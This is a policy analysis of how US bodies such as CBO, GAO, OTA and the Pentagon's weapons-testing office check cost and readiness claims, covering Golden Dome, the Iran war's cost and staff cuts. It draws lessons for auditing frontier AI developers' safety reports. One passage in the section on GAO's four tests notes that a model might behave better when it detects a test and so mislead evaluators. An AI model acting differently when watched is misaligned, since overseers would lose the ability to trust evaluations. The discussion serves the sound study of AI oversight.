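Guetlein rejects the comparison. Before CBO's report came out, he told lawmakers that outside estimators "just take the cost of a legacy system, and they multiply it out". Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports his argument that the Pentagon now buys weapons differently and is "laser-focused on affordability". He later said that CBO had relied on ideas from the early 2000s, when planners wanted to defend small areas, and had overlooked newer technology such as AI and directed energy.

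He has a point about the ground layers. Mosher acknowledged that CBO mostly started from existing systems, because their costs are known, and that new technology could reduce costs over time. But he doubted that lasers in space would be ready soon enough to help. Estimates based on past programs tend to be too high when a sponsor really has found a cheaper method.

The criticism is less convincing for the interceptors. No country has deployed a fleet of them, so CBO could not have scaled up from an older one. So many satellites are needed mainly because of the way they orbit. Faster interceptors or a quicker decision to fire would reduce the number, but Guetlein has not published by how much.

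He has also said he won't put the interceptors into production unless they are affordable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports that he said CBO's estimate for them did not meet the program's cost targets. He and CBO therefore seem to agree that the Pentagon could not build the interceptors within its budget at CBO's price.

Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, concluded that the two totals are for different systems. He said the gap "can only mean one thing": the administration is not building what Trump ordered. His own analysis had also found that about $1 trillion would buy a limited shield. He thinks $185 billion would pay for an incremental improvement on today's defences.

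Harrison is probably right about the main reason, but CBO's report allows for another. The armed services could buy some of the missiles from their own budgets, so the cost would never appear in the Golden Dome budget. The administration could then be building more than $185 billion worth of missile defence while accurately reporting the program's own spending.

### What an estimate can prove without the design

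Hussein (2026) reported that CBO called its work "one illustrative approach rather than an estimate of a specific Administration proposal". CBO estimated that a mid-sized version of the shield Trump ordered, built with mostly familiar technology, would cost about $1.2 trillion. That estimate cannot prove that $185 billion is too low for whatever the Pentagon is actually building.

CBO could show that the public promises are inconsistent without seeing Guetlein's plans, using only the executive order and some physics. Trump promised a shield with space-based interceptors for less than $200 billion. Unless costs fall dramatically or other budgets cover a large share, he has to either spend more than that or give up much of the shield.

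Congress can also use the result to decide which details to ask for. A lawmaker who knows that interceptors make up 60% of the total can ask how many Guetlein plans to buy and at what price. Without them, CBO's total falls to $448 billion, so the answer would settle more of the dispute than another study of the ground radars.

Because Golden Dome's design is secret, Guetlein can say that any outside estimate describes the wrong system, and outsiders cannot check. A frontier developer could respond the same way to an outside estimate of a model's training compute. Such a reply deserves some weight because it may be true, but much less if the sponsor or developer has refused to share the correct details even in confidence.

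Whether that happened here is partly in dispute. The day after the report received wide attention, Guetlein said CBO "didn't come and ask us what we're building", and he cited the threat from foreign intelligence services as the reason for publishing so little. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) notes that CBO would not say at the time whether it had contacted his office. In August, Mosher said CBO had asked for briefings and received none, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). He did not say when the requests began, so both accounts could be true. By August, however, Guetlein's office knew that CBO wanted the information.

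The risk of foreign spying is a good reason not to publish the design, but not a good reason to withhold it from government analysts with security clearances. Members of Congress from both parties have also complained that the Pentagon won't tell them what the system includes or where the money is going. Mosher said a briefing probably wouldn't have changed the $1.2 trillion estimate, since Merkley had asked for the cost of Trump's order. But a briefing could have allowed CBO to produce a second estimate for the actual plan.

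CBO could do something closer to this in 2000, when President Clinton was considering a smaller missile defence. Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, reports that the Pentagon had for months given only a figure of $12.7 billion, which covered deployment from 1999 to 2005, while CBO estimated nearly $49 billion for a larger system through 2015. But CBO thanked the Pentagon's missile defence staff for their help, and the Pentagon had described that system's planned phases, so readers could at least see which phases each figure covered.

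CBO can also decline to give a total. In *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review*, it found three of the review's proposals too vague to cost in full. A notional estimate of Golden Dome was more useful to Congress than no estimate, but the headline figure was repeated much more widely than the conditions attached to it.

### Ships and the war with Iran

CBO's disagreements with the Pentagon are often much smaller when both are estimating the same thing. In *An Analysis of the Navy's 2025 Shipbuilding Plan*, CBO's cost estimate was about 17% higher than the Navy's. The Navy had published how many ships of each type it wanted to buy and when, so the two mainly disagreed about price. CBO expected shipbuilding costs to keep rising faster than general inflation, and it made its own assumptions about the size of ships the Navy had not yet designed.

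CBO and the military can disagree about cost even when the plan is published. CBO's *Defense and National Security* page also describes an estimate for 18 medium landing ships that was two to roughly three times the Navy's. The Navy could not attribute that difference to CBO counting the wrong number of ships.

The cost of the war with Iran was easier for CBO to estimate, because most of it had already been incurred. The US campaign began on February 28, 2026. In a letter dated March 5, Boyle (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked CBO what it would cost. CBO estimated in September that the war had cost $38 billion through August 1. *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that $21.7 billion of this was for replacing munitions and $10.4 billion for extra flying hours. Fuel and lost equipment made up most of the rest.

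The Pentagon does not disclose how many missile interceptors it has, so CBO compared the number reportedly fired with the total the Pentagon had ever bought. It estimated that between half and two-thirds of the stock had been used since June 2025. CBO could do this because there was public evidence of purchases and launches, which does not exist for a satellite that is still being planned.

The Pentagon's figures rose over the same months:

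| Source | Period covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon comptroller | to mid-May | $29 billion |
| Pentagon inspector general | to June 29 | $33.4 billion |
| CBO | to August 1 | $38 billion |
| Pentagon, projected in July | to September 30 | $37.5 billion |
| Pentagon | to late October | over $47 billion |

*Epic Fury's Epic Cost* (Gordon, 2026) gives the May figure, and Al-Monitor's *Iran war to cost US $37.5B by end of September* (2026) gives the July projection. The Pentagon gave no figure for August 1, so a fair comparison needs an adjustment. Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports CBO's view that each further month would cost $2 billion at a low level of violence and $3 billion if the fighting intensified. Adding one such month to the inspector general's total gives about $35.5 billion to $36.5 billion, and CBO's estimate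 is only 4% to 7% higher than that.

The July projection looks less realistic. At CBO's monthly rates, the war would have cost $42 billion to $44 billion by the end of September, at least 12% more than the Pentagon had told the Senate. In late October, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026) reported a new Pentagon total. CBO's rates imply about $44 billion to $47 billion by that date, so the Pentagon's count had matched CBO's and may have exceeded it.

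The agreement is partly luck, because the two sides counted different things. The Pentagon's July projection included military pay but not damage to bases, while CBO left out anything already in the regular budget. CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion* reported that officials in the spring put the true cost closer to $50 billion than to the $25 billion the Pentagon was then reporting. The lower figure did not fully count damaged equipment and bases.

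### How accurate CBO has been

CBO can never check its Golden Dome estimate against the actual cost, because nobody is going to build that exact system. Its budget projections are easier to check. CBO (2026) compared its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 with the actual results, after adjusting for laws passed in between. Revenue was 6% higher than projected, spending was 2% higher, and the deficit was $214 billion smaller.

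Tariffs explain much of the error. CBO assumes that current policies will continue, so it expected $76 billion from customs duties. Trump then raised tariffs, and the government collected $195 billion. Excluding customs duties, the deficit was $95 billion smaller than projected, an error of 0.3% of GDP, which is much smaller than usual for CBO.

Since the 1980s, the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the coming budget year have missed revenue by an average of 6% and spending by 3%, in either direction. Its average error for the deficit is 1.1% of GDP. These averages measure how large the errors are, but not whether they tend in one direction. An office that alternated between 6% too high and 6% too low would have the same average error as one that was always 6% too high, but only the second would consistently mislead Congress in one direction.

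CBO also compares its economic forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters, and has generally found all three about equally accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that independence produces better forecasts. The White House may exaggerate less because it knows CBO will publish a rival figure a few weeks later, but the comparison cannot test this because CBO existed throughout the period.

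None of these figures is strong evidence of how well CBO estimates the cost of weapons. Tax revenue is similar from one year to the next, and analysts get a new result every 12 months. But a missile shield may take decades to build, and its design will change during that time.

### Independent budget offices abroad

Comparing countries is one way to study what happens without an independent office. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Forecasts were more optimistic during booms. Chile was an exception, which Frankel attributed to its practice of asking independent expert panels for the most important economic assumptions.

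Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that governments with deficits above the European limit of 3% of GDP tended to forecast a rapid improvement that did not arrive. These forecasts let them appear to comply without cutting spending or raising taxes. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the forecasts. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, likewise found that countries with independent budget watchdogs had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts.

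These are correlations, and a country that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a watchdog, so the watchdog may get credit for the effect of attitudes that came before it. Comparing the same country before and after helps only partly, because governments often create these offices after a financial crisis, when voters and lenders are watching the budget closely anyway. In 2013 the European Union required euro countries to use independently produced or endorsed economic forecasts. The rule forced some reluctant governments to change, but it coincided with tighter European supervision and a recovery from the debt crisis, so its own effect is hard to measure.

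Independence may also be of limited use when the government still supplies the data. *Fiscal Forecast Errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) studied 15 European countries and found political bias even in budget forecasts by the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, neither of which stands for election there. The paper suggested that these forecasters had absorbed some of the bias in the governments' information. CBO had the opposite problem with Golden Dome because it received almost no information from the government.

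Britain addressed the question of access when it created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The OBR produces the government's official forecast, so the finance ministry normally has no competing forecast to defend. By law, the OBR may see any government information it reasonably needs, but this right is hard to use when officials don't mention that the information exists. In 2024, the OBR found that finance ministry officials had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets when it prepared its forecast that March.

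The government can also bypass the office. In September 2022, Prime Minister Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold British government bonds, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. The missing forecast was only one cause of the sell-off, but Parliament later passed a law that requires an OBR assessment of large tax and spending plans. The OBR has also been too optimistic despite its independence, overestimating British productivity growth for years.

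The Dutch planning bureau, CPB, gets detailed plans from political parties that have no legal duty to supply them. It is formally part of the economics ministry but works independently, and it has calculated the effects of parties' election manifestos since 1986. Parties that take part have to turn their promises into specific measures that CPB can cost. CPB then applies the same assumptions to every party and publishes the results side by side. Most large parties have usually agreed to this, partly because refusing suggests that their sums don't add up. But the threat of embarrassment has limits, as Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the most seats in 2023 without submitting its manifesto.

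## The Government Accountability Office as auditor of other people's estimates

GAO mostly reviews how an agency produced its own estimate and tells Congress whether the estimate is reliable. This takes fewer analysts than producing a separate estimate, as CAPE and CBO do, but an agency can follow every rule of good estimating and still get the number wrong.

### The Comptroller General and the right to records

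The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term, which outlasts any President and leaves no reappointment to worry about. The President nominates someone, normally from a list that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a specific cause, such as neglect of duty.

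This protection is weaker during a vacancy. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and in November 2026 GAO still had an acting head, Orice W. Brown. A long term also doesn't protect GAO's budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting it by about half, although Congress eventually kept it level. FedScoop reports that GAO also fended off an attempt that year by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, to set up a team inside the agency.

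Federal law requires agencies to give GAO the records it needs about their work and spending. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General can make a formal demand, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. In 2002 a judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General had no standing to bring it. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that GAO can go to court. Some exceptions remain, including for foreign intelligence work and for certain internal documents if the White House certifies that releasing them would seriously impair the government's operations.

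GAO has no general right to see a private company's records. Many government contracts let it examine records that relate directly to the contract, but the Supreme Court read this right narrowly in 1983. GAO had asked drug companies for their research and marketing costs, and the court denied it access to costs the companies had not charged to their government contracts. A frontier developer that sells a model to the Pentagon might therefore have to show GAO the records of that sale, but it could probably withhold its training records, since it trained the model for all its customers.

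### Twelve steps and four tests

GAO's cost guide divides estimating into 12 steps. Most match how CAPE's analysts work, from describing the program to working out a range of likely costs. GAO also expects analysts to find out which assumptions matter most by changing one at a time, to document the estimate, to present it to managers for approval, and to update it as actual costs come in.

Auditors judge the estimate against 18 best practices, which GAO groups into four tests. One test is whether the estimate is comprehensive, meaning that it covers the program's whole life without omitting or double-counting anything. To check this, auditors look for a "work breakdown structure", a list that splits the product into parts and each part into smaller ones. The costs of the small parts must add up to the cost of the whole.

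An estimate is well documented if an analyst who has never seen the program could repeat it. Leotta (2025) lists the material that GAO's auditors request, including the estimators' working model in its original format, such as a spreadsheet. Auditors who had only a printed total could not check the formulas or test the effect of changing an assumption.

To apply the third test, "accurate," auditors check that the analysts chose suitable methods, adjusted for inflation, made few arithmetical mistakes and drew on the actual costs of similar programs. They also check that the analysts keep the estimate up to date and explain any gap between planned and actual costs. These checks cannot establish that the estimate is right, because nobody yet knows what the program will cost.

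For a cost estimate to pass the credibility test, analysts must vary its main assumptions, quantify the risks, check the largest costs by a second method and compare the total with an independent estimate. Under GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices*, the independent estimate must be detailed enough for the two teams to reconcile their figures and justify the differences.

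Auditors grade each practice as not met, minimally met, partially met, substantially met or met. As Wilder (2024) explains, they average these grades within each test but not across the tests. If an estimate is only partially credible, GAO calls it unreliable, no matter how good its documentation is.

A program can pass GAO's credibility test without an independent estimate because GAO averages the grades for the test's four practices. GAO usually converts the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and treats an average of about 4 as substantially met. A program that fully meets three practices but has no independent estimate scores (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4, and passes. Most programs without an independent estimate have other weaknesses too. In *Naval Reactors*, GAO marked down a project for handling spent nuclear fuel whose contractor had relied on cross-checks by its own subcontractors.

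### A computer system that passed at the second attempt

The Pentagon is building the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system for vetting people for government jobs and security clearances. The project began in 2016, after two cyberattacks exposed files on more than 22 million people, and the Pentagon expected to finish it in 2019. It missed that date and several later ones. In 2023, GAO found that the program's latest cost estimate was "not reliable", as quoted by MeriTalk.

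Early in 2024, the Pentagon stopped developing NBIS to rethink the project. By the end of that fiscal year, it had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems that NBIS should already have replaced. The agency in charge then decided to modernise the old systems instead of building everything from scratch, and the Pentagon gave a more senior official authority to approve the program's main steps. In April 2025, the program produced a new cost estimate of $2.2 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2031. CAPE made an independent estimate detailed enough to reconcile with the program's.

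Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told a House subcommittee how GAO had graded the new estimate and the program's schedule, for which GAO has a separate set of four tests:

| Cost estimate | Grade | Schedule | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Substantially met | Comprehensive | Substantially met |
| Well documented | Met | Controlled | Substantially met |
| Accurate | Substantially met | Well constructed | Partially met |
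| Credible | Met | Credible | Partially met |

The program's cost estimate passed GAO's review, but its schedule did not. The program's managers had not identified the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date, or calculated their chances of finishing on time. They replied that a critical path would misrepresent how they work, because their programmers build and revise software in short cycles. But in April 2025 they had promised to meet all of GAO's standards for schedules. The Pentagon had also agreed in 2021 to fix the schedule and had not done so.

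These two results are hard to reconcile, because programmers cost more the longer they work, so the cost estimate depends on a schedule that GAO considers unreliable. Czyz also lists grades for only four of the usual six practices under accuracy. The other two are updating the estimate with actual costs and explaining the differences, and GAO probably left them out because the estimate was so new. GAO's pass is good evidence that the analysts did their work properly, but much weaker evidence that $2.2 billion will be enough.

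GAO's failing grades can be more informative. In 2017 it reviewed the Navy's $11.4 billion estimate for CVN 79, the second aircraft carrier of the Ford class, after the cost of the first had risen from $10.5 billion to $12.9 billion. The estimate substantially met the comprehensive test but only partially met the other three. The Navy had been optimistic about labour hours, had used old data and had not justified the savings it expected over the first ship. GAO concluded that $11.4 billion was probably too little, and by 2025 the Navy's own figure was about $13 billion. However, one correct warning is weak evidence of GAO's accuracy, because most large weapons cost more than planned and an auditor who failed every estimate would usually look right.

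### The weapons programs in 2026

GAO also collects figures on many programs at once. The 104 weapons programs in its 2026 assessment are expected to cost a combined total of more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. That total excludes classified programs and the cost of operating the weapons. Among 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported increases totalling $122 billion, 16 reported decreases totalling $47 billion, and ten reported no change.

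GAO found that a major program now expects to take just over 12 years from its start until troops have a first usable version. The 43 programs that had reached that point took 11 years on average, so the newer ones expect to be somewhat slower. The 12-year figure is the assessment's best known, but Army Times misreported it in a headline that called the programs "12 years behind schedule".

The true average is probably longer than 12 years, because GAO can't include six programs that have not yet set a new delivery date, most of them after long delays. The expected average for the 17 programs that have a date but have not yet delivered is 149 months. If the six missing programs each took 200 months, the average for all 23 would be about 162 months, or 13 and a half years. A late program can therefore keep the reported average down by not setting a new date.

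Some of the official dates also look doubtful. The Navy has moved the date for its Columbia-class submarine by only six months, though it expects the first boat at least 18 months late. Eight programs postponed tests or production decisions over the past year without moving their delivery dates. GAO relies heavily on what program offices report. It can point out that a date looks unrealistic, but it doesn't publish its own date for each weapon.

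### How often agencies do what GAO recommends

GAO can only recommend, which is an obvious objection to using it as a model. The limit is partly constitutional. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not decide on automatic budget cuts, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

Agencies nevertheless carry out most of GAO's recommendations. Legis1 (2026) reports that by January 2026 they had implemented 77% of those GAO had made five years earlier. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) covers a separate group of 2,148 recommendations made since 2011 about duplicated programs and possible savings. Agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of them and partly addressed another 5%.

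These rates give a small correction to a form the same weight as a reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons. The recommendations that agencies resist are often the ones that would expose their costs. GAO asked NASA to publish separate cost and schedule estimates for its Moon rocket if it kept flying it after the first two missions, but NASA made no progress over the past year. GAO (2026) adds that NASA has not taken steps towards estimating the full cost of the Artemis III mission. Since 2022, the Pentagon has agreed to many of GAO's recommendations on weapons buying but has not fully carried them out. In July 2026 it agreed to another, that programs on its fast track should start with mature technology. Almost half of the programs that joined the track between 2018 and 2025 started without it.

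Five years is also a long time to wait for a frontier developer to fix a safety problem. GAO's leverage comes mainly from Congress, which can turn a recommendation into law or withhold an agency's funding, but a private developer doesn't depend on Congress for its budget.

### The four tests for a developer's safety report

Frontier developers usually publish a safety report with a new model, describing how they tested it and why they consider it safe to release. GAO's tests translate into one question each:

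| Test | Question for the safety report |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Does the report cover every serious way the model could cause harm, in each setting where people will use it, and justify whatever it leaves out? |
| Well documented | Could a qualified outsider with access to the developer's files repeat the tests and get the same results? |
| Accurate | Did the developer use suitable tests, report them correctly and compare its earlier forecasts with what happened after release? |
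| Credible | Would the conclusion survive if the main assumptions were wrong, and has an independent team reached it too? |

The second question is the one that applies best to AI developers. An auditor could ask for test transcripts and scoring code, just as GAO asks for the spreadsheet. The developer would have a good reason not to publish some of this material, such as the details of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but it could show that material to an auditor in confidence.

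A comprehensive safety report is harder to define than a comprehensive cost estimate. Engineers can list every part of a ship and add up the costs, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm, and the harms don't add up to a total that an auditor could check.

The accuracy test is the hardest to apply to AI, because it relies on comparing forecasts with results. A ship's final cost is eventually known, but the worst AI harms may be rare. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. It has a 97% chance of getting through three years without one (0.99³), while a model that is 100 times safer has a 99.97% chance. A clean three-year record is therefore almost no evidence of which model a developer has.

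An independent team adds credibility, but it might miss the same problems as the developer. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, both teams may see the same misleading behaviour, much as two cost teams can include the same unusable silos in their estimates. GAO's audits are also slow compared with AI development. The NBIS review took 11 months, and a developer may have replaced its model before such an audit ends.

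GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021, before chatbots based on large models became popular. It has four parts, on governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each lists questions for auditors to ask and evidence to collect. An auditor might ask who is responsible for a system, whether its data suit its purpose and whether anyone checks that it still works after deployment. These questions suit a program that sorts benefit claims, but they are harder to answer for a frontier model, which has no single purpose against which to judge its data or performance. The framework is also mainly about how well an organisation manages its AI, so a developer could do well under it and still publish a wrong claim about what its model can do.

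### Technology advice for Congress

Congress once had a separate office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from 1974 to 1995. At its peak it had about 140 employees and a budget of $22 million. Its studies took 18 months on average and set out the consequences of different policies without recommending one. A board with members from both parties and both chambers directed the work. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts OTA's output at about 750 reports.

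Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, soon after Republicans won control of the House. Graves and Schuman (2020) argue in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the motive was mainly symbolic, since the new leaders wanted to cut part of Congress's own budget before cutting the executive branch. Some Republicans also resented OTA's work on President Reagan's planned missile shield, a forerunner of Golden Dome, and thought OTA's staff leaned left. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still supported closing it. Only OTA's director, its board and committee chairs could request studies, so most members of Congress had little reason to defend it.

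GAO took over part of this role in 2019 by creating a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. GAO's leaders chose to create the team, so a later Comptroller General could shrink or dissolve it.

The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), would give the team a basis in law. The team's staff would have "complete research independence", and GAO could hire AI specialists for the team outside the usual civil service rules. NSCEB describes the office as permanent in its summary of the bill, but Congress would have to reauthorise it after ten years. The commission was still looking for sponsors in both chambers when it published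 the summary.

The draft would authorise $13.4 million a year, or at most about $134,000 per current staff member. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today. Zach Graves, who has long campaigned for a successor to OTA, thinks an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million. The draft would also let the office brief members of Congress on classified subjects, but would give it no new right to obtain records from AI companies.

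## The Pentagon's weapons-testing office and its reduction since 2025

GAO judges estimates from documents, while the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials in which troops use new weapons under realistic conditions. This is the nearest defence equivalent to checking an AI developer's safety-readiness claim, because DOT&E judges a working product and the law requires its findings before a major weapon goes into full production.

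Congress created the office in 1983, after the services' own testing had let through notorious failures such as the M16 rifle, which often jammed in combat in Vietnam. The Senate approved it by 91 to 5, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Defense News reports that the office took on live-fire testing in 1986, following allegations that the Army had misled Congress about its Bradley armoured vehicle. In a live-fire test, crews shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it and the people inside would survive.

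### What the director can stop

The U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with "typical military users". Computer modelling alone does not count. The services' own test teams run the trials. The director must first approve the plan and its funding in writing, and decides how many units to buy for testing. The contractor's employees may not take part unless the military plans to depend on them in combat. These rules cover major programs, and *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) puts the threshold at $525 million for development or $3 billion for purchases.

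After the trials, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An effective missile hits its target, and a suitable one is reliable enough that ordinary troops can keep it working. Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary of Defense, who can add comments but cannot edit the findings.

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires the Pentagon to finish testing a weapon and wait until Congress has the office's report before starting full production, but the report does not have to be favourable. Once Congress has it, the Secretary could approve full production of a missile the same day, even if the office reported that the missile does not work. Press accounts often overstate this requirement as a veto. CBS News, for example, reported in June 2025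 that no weapon can go into full production without the office's "signoff".

The director can veto a bad test, because a program cannot start its operational test until the director approves the plan, and it cannot move past low-rate production until it completes the test. But a service can give a weapon to its troops before these steps, and then the director only has to report as soon as practicable.

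### The F-35's trial at sea

The F-35 fighter shows how much difference this makes. On July 31, 2015, the Marine Corps declared its version, the F-35B, ready for combat. It cited as part of the evidence what it called an operational test that May, when six of the jets spent nearly two weeks on the assault ship USS Wasp.

Michael Gilmore, then the director, disagreed in a memo that July. He wrote that the trial was not an operational test in any sense and could not show that the jet was ready for real deployments. The ship carried almost none of the other aircraft that would normally compete for deck space, the jets lacked some of their combat equipment, and contractors helped maintain them. Even so, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six jets flyable on any given day.

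The Marines went ahead with their declaration, which the law allowed because they were not deciding on full production. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made the memo public in September. Gilmore's point was that the trial could not support the Marines' claim, and that remained true even though they sent the jet to Japan in 2017 and used it in combat the next year without any disaster that would have vindicated him.

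Operational testing of the F-35 began in December 2018 and took almost five years, largely because the Pentagon was late in finishing a simulator for threats it could not reproduce in the air. The office delivered its report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full production a month later. By then Lockheed Martin had already delivered almost 1,000 jets. The Pentagon had obeyed the law, since all of these jets officially came from "low-rate" production, but it had bought them before receiving the report meant to inform the purchase.

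The testing office's findings cannot stop a program, so its influence depends mostly on who reads them. Particle.news' *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's weapons-testing watchdog* reports that the office described the F-35's reliability and software problems and challenged the Army's claim that a hypersonic weapon was ready. Findings like these can embarrass a service and give Congress a reason to withhold money.

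### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, no more than one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. Press reports usually gave the total as 46, counting the executive separately. Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He gave the office seven days to notify the civilians who would lose their jobs and to end all contractor support.

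Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times put it at 94 people, including 12 from the military, while CBS News reported 118 civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of them were filled. The order therefore removed 76% of the authorised posts. The office later got some back, as GAO's breakdown shows:

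| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126, probably because it leaves out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Cyber is nearly back to its former size, but the land warfare team still has only about a quarter of its former posts.

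Hegseth wrote that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, about 80% of the roughly $377 million that CBS News gives as the office's annual cost. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200. Even if the order removed 200 contractors and 96 civilian posts, each would have to cost an average of about $1 million a year to explain the savings. Either most of the savings came from other contract spending, such as research and data work, or the figure was too high. Senator Warren and other members of Congress asked in August 2026 who had calculated the figure. Without a record of the calculation, it would fail GAO's documentation test.

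The official reasons may also be incomplete. Several anonymous sources told Albon that the office had angered senior leaders by adding Golden Dome to the list of programs whose testing it supervises. They also described older tensions with the services, and nobody has published a document showing which explanation is right. But supervising Golden Dome's tests was hardly a "non-statutory" function, since the law specifically requires operational testing before any element of the ballistic missile defence system goes beyond low-rate production.

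Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, also questioned whether the cuts were advisable and said they would reverse a policy set by Congress. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could carry out its legal duties, which include an annual report that ran to 498 pages for 2024.

### What GAO found

GAO examined the results of the reorganisation between January and June 2026. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO they had taken on extra programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that electronic warfare was one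 of the gaps.

The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The number of programs per civilian post still rose, from about 2.1 before the cuts to 5.8 at the lowest staffing level. It was 3.8 once the office had 45 posts again. These ratios probably understate the change, because they leave out the contractors who had done much of the analysis.

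Most of those analysts worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre. IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data, so when the Pentagon stopped IDA's contract, the action officers lost access to the data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made classified weapons harder to oversee.

GAO was also concerned about the Pentagon's fast track, the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. The law does not explicitly put these programs under the office's oversight, and action officers feared that the military services could use the fast track to avoid testing.

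GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, and much of its evidence came from staff who had to absorb the extra work and have an interest in a larger office. But the fall in staff and the loss of data don't depend on their opinions. A year is too short to see most of the effects, since many weapons take years to go from testing to widespread use.

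### Whether the services can test their own weapons

Supporters of the cuts argue that the services already have test teams and that delay can be dangerous too, because troops who wait an extra year for a better weapon have to fight with the old one. In November 2025, Hegseth summed up his approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

That could be a sensible trade if it means accepting more failed projects in return for getting good weapons sooner. But cutting the testing office is a strange way to achieve it, because the office measures operational risk, and with fewer testers the Pentagon knows less about how its weapons will perform in combat.

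The military services' teams run the tests, and the office checks whether the tests can support the conclusions, so it does not simply duplicate their work. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, says that military testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders want weapons in use quickly. The trial on the Wasp was an example. Warren's office also writes that the services have been reducing their own testing capacity, which would make them poor substitutes for the testing office.

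The argument about delay is harder to settle. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have not found that the office's testing causes undue delays or costs. GAO's review doesn't show how much time the reorganisation saved, if any, and losing the test data for two months is unlikely to have sped up oversight. In a December 2025 report, GAO had suggested saving time by involving testers earlier, when problems are easier to fix. According to Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of that report's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

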